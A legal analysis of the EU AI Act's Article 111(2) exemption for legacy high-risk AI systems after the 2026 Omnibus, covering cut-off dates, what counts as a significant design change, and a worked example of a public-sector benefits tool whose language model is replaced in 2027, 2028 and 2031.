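When the high-risk rules start to apply, courts and agencies will already be using many tools that have not undergone a conformity assessment. Article 111(2), as replaced by the Omnibus, allows most of these systems to stay in use without one until their design changes significantly. An update to such a tool can therefore determine whether the Act applies to it.

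### The exemption and its deadlines

The text that the European Union adopted in July 2026 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III". The Act applies to the operators of such a system, including its provider and deployers, only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. The bans in Article 5 apply whether or not the design changes.

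Chapter III has no single date of application because its sections apply from different dates. Recital 39 of the Omnibus refers to systems released before the "relevant provisions" apply, so the sensible cut-off is the date the high-risk rules start to apply. For the benefits tool, that is 2 December 2027.

Until July, the cut-off looked likely to be earlier. The European Commission's May draft on classification still gave 2 August 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in June that, under that draft, tools launched between that date and December 2027 would get no exemption. The final text extends the exemption to them.

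Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 "in any case", a requirement the European Commission's *Recital 177* page explains by public accountability. This deadline is the one in the original Act, and "in any case" seems to set an end date for the exemption without removing it before then. An unchanged benefits tool therefore has up to 32 months after the cut-off to comply, while an unchanged hiring tool for private companies has no final deadline. A legal update on Mondaq (2026), however, calls it unclear whether the Omnibus delays the dates for public authorities.

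The deadline may not cover tools that companies use on behalf of public authorities. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers tools used by public authorities "or on behalf of" them, but Article 111(2) mentions only use by public authorities. A company that ranks housing applicants for a city could argue that its tool never has to comply. A court should probably reject that argument, because accountability matters just as much when an authority outsources the work.

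Article 111(1) sets separate dates for AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems, such as the Visa Information System and the asylum database Eurodac. Components released before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. The Omnibus did not change either date.

The exemption also affects claimants' right to an explanation. Article 86 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to provide one, but the Act does not yet apply to deployers of legacy systems. If an agency used an unchanged tool to help refuse a claim in 2029, the claimant would probably have to rely on data protection law and national administrative law for an explanation.

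### A test without an initial assessment

Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes in their designs", which under Recital 177 is equivalent in substance to substantial modification. But Article 3(23) compares a change with an initial conformity assessment, and a legacy system has none. CERRE notes the same problem with general-purpose AI systems, which also lack an assessed baseline, and concludes that the framework can't apply to them in quite the same way.

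The condition that a change was not foreseen in the initial assessment is always met, because these tools never had one. The vendor's best reply is that some changes are part of the design. If the vendor built the tool to be retrained every quarter by a fixed method, retraining it in 2028 arguably doesn't change the design. Some version of this argument must be right for tools that adapt by themselves, because they would otherwise lose the exemption within days. The argument is much less convincing for a new language model, even one promised in the vendor's 2026 product plan, because a plan doesn't show how the new model will treat claimants.

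The condition that compliance "is affected" is harder to adapt, because a legacy tool may never have met Article 15. If only a loss of compliance counted, vendors could freely change tools that never complied. The vendor therefore has to compare the changed tool with the tool as it stood just before the cut-off. It should ask whether the change gives a real reason to think that the tool now does worse on anything Articles 9 to 15 regulate, such as its accuracy for self-employed claimants or the completeness of its logs.

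There is also no assessed purpose to compare with, so the comparison has to use the purpose that the vendor stated before the cut-off. Recital 177 mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111(2) mentions only designs, as does Recital 39. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1* (2023) shows that the equivalent rule for older medical devices covers both, so a vendor could argue that the legislators left purpose out of the article deliberately. If that were right, the vendor could start selling the benefits tool for asylum decisions in 2029 without any assessment. That would be hard to reconcile with "equivalent in substance", and the better reading is that a new purpose ends the exemption too.

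On this approach, small updates add up, because the vendor compares each version with the tool of December 2027 and not with last month's.

The medical-device guidance treats most security patches as not significant, and it suggests that some other changes are harmless too. According to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2020), a law firm's summary of the guidance's first version, corrections of errors that pose no safety risk and changes to the look of the interface are also generally not significant. A device manufacturer's notified body can also confirm in writing that a change is not significant. The benefits vendor lacks this option because it assesses its own system.

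### Type, model and unit in an online service

Recital 39 extends the exemption to later sales. If a vendor lawfully released at least one unit of a "type and model" before the cut-off, it may keep supplying other units without additional requirements, as long as the design "remains unchanged". An agency that first buys the benefits tool in 2029 could therefore receive one that nobody has assessed.

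This is more generous than ordinary product law. Under the Blue Guide, each individual product is placed on the market separately, whatever its type. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a microcontroller designed before that law applies. The manufacturer may not have to redesign it, but new units still need a risk assessment and a conformity assessment.

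DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) supports the more generous rule because the idea of an individual unit fits software poorly. It argues that the rule should be in Article 111 itself because a recital would not give enough legal certainty. The legislators left it in the recital, so an authority could still argue that a tool supplied to a new agency in 2029 was not on the market before December 2027.

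That argument is weaker for software than for microcontrollers. In the same draft, the European Commission treats every copy of a downloadable program as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers that version. Later versions keep the original date unless they are substantial modifications. The result is much the same as under Recital 39, although the guidance covers only the Cyber Resilience Act.

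The recital's terms still have to be translated for an online service:

- **Unit.** If the vendor runs one installation for all its customers, a new agency gets a login and not a copy. The nearest thing to a unit is the agency's subscription. Where each agency has its own installation, that installation is the unit.
- **Model.** The word means a product model, as with cars, and not the language model inside the tool. A new language model can still turn the tool into a different product model.
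- **Type.** The Act does not define it, and the trade name can't be decisive, or a vendor could keep the exemption by never renaming anything. As Star reports, the final Cyber Resilience Act guidance treats builds with different components, configurations or features as distinct products, for instance a basic and a pro edition. By analogy, an edition of the benefits tool with a fraud module that first appears in 2028 would not be exempt.

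Applied strictly, that analogy would make every agency's own threshold or prompt a separate product, so the exemption would rarely cover a new customer. It seems more sensible to count settings that customers could already choose in 2027 as part of the existing model, and to exclude components added later.

"Remains unchanged" should mean "not significantly changed", since the recital's last sentence and Article 111(2) both refer to *significant* change. If the phrase were read literally, a vendor that updates its service every week would lose the right to sign up new agencies as soon as it altered any detail of the design, while its existing customers stayed exempt.

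### Three updates to the benefits tool

Suppose the agency has used the benefits tool since October 2026, and the vendor replaces the language model in 2027, 2028 and 2031.

If the vendor releases the update in September 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply yet, so it will not need a conformity assessment, however many recommendations change. Article 111(2) covers only changes made from the cut-off onwards, and the updated tool becomes the baseline for later changes. If the release is delayed until mid-December, the same update will probably end the tool's exemption.

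The May 2028 update is a significant change because a new language model nearly always gives a real reason for doubt. The vendor therefore has to comply with the Act in full without waiting for August 2030, and it needs its first conformity assessment before it releases the update. The agency takes on a deployer's duties at the same moment, so it needs to hear about the update well in advance. If the vendor had only repaired an access check, nothing would have changed for either of them.

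An agency that runs its own copy might decline the new model, but agencies using a shared online service don't have that option. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the Commission's original proposal would have required the vendor, after a substantial modification, to make both future units and those already in operation compliant. The final recital doesn't mention units in operation, and Article 111(2) depends on whether "those systems" have changed. An agency with an unchanged copy therefore has a good argument that its exemption lasts until August 2030.

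The 2028 update could also come from the model supplier without notice. Article 111(2) requires only that the system be "subject to" the change, so the vendor need not have made it. An unannounced replacement could end the exemption without the vendor or the agency knowing, leaving the vendor with no technical file and the agency with new duties. Using a fixed model version protects a legacy tool only until the supplier retires that version, which may well happen before 2030.

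By 2031 the tool has been through an assessment, so the ordinary rules on substantial modification and declared changes apply. They would apply even without the 2028 update, because the tool would then have needed an assessment by August 2030. By contrast, a private hiring tool that nobody had significantly changed since 2027 would first come under the high-risk rules with the 2031 replacement.

### Incentives to rush, freeze or relabel

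A vendor can gain from releasing a tool just before the cut-off. Since releasing one unit by then is enough under Recital 39, a vendor could supply a tool to one small town in November 2027 and sell it to 200 agencies the following year. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reports that the EU's data protection authorities raised this danger while the Omnibus was still a proposal. They accepted that some delay might be justified but warned against extended periods in which companies release high-risk systems before the core requirements apply.

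A vendor benefits from releasing a tool before the rules apply only if the tool is more or less finished. If the vendor has to rebuild it in 2028, the tool loses its exemption. For public-sector tools, the exemption also lasts only 32 months, so the incentive to release early is stronger for tools sold to private employers.

A more serious worry is that a vendor may keep an old model even when it knows a newer one treats carers more fairly, because switching would mean a full assessment. Carers would then keep getting worse recommendations because of a rule meant to ease the transition. Treating narrow fixes leniently helps with security flaws and simple errors, but it can't remove this incentive unless model replacements are exempt too.

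The cheapest option for a vendor is to make the change and call it minor. This is easier with a legacy tool than with an assessed one because the Act does not require the vendor to keep a technical file, so an authority that becomes suspicious in 2029 may find no record of what the tool was like in 2027. But a court might well expect a vendor relying on the exemption to prove that the design has not changed significantly. A careful vendor would therefore save a dated record before December 2027 of the model version, system prompt, filters, thresholds and the tool's recommendations on a fixed set of claims. An agency can require the same record in its contract.

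The lawmakers' reasons justify part of the exemption. Recital 177 mentions legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use. Continuity is a strong reason where an agency already depends on a tool, since switching it off on 2 December 2027 could delay payments to people who need them. Recital 40 of the Omnibus also cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Those delays explain why the rules start in December 2027, but they justify a further exemption only if the standards and authorities are still missing then.

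None of this is a strong reason to give an unassessed tool to an agency that first buys it in 2029, because that agency has no existing use to protect. The best defence of the "type and model" rule is that, without it, a single new customer of a shared service would oblige the vendor to bring the whole tool into compliance, and some vendors would turn new customers away. But a competitor that launches a similar tool in 2028 has to pay for compliance from its first sale, so the rule also gives older products a price advantage. A public buyer can offset this by making a conformity assessment a condition of the contract. The vendor has less reason to refuse because it will need one by August 2030 anyway.
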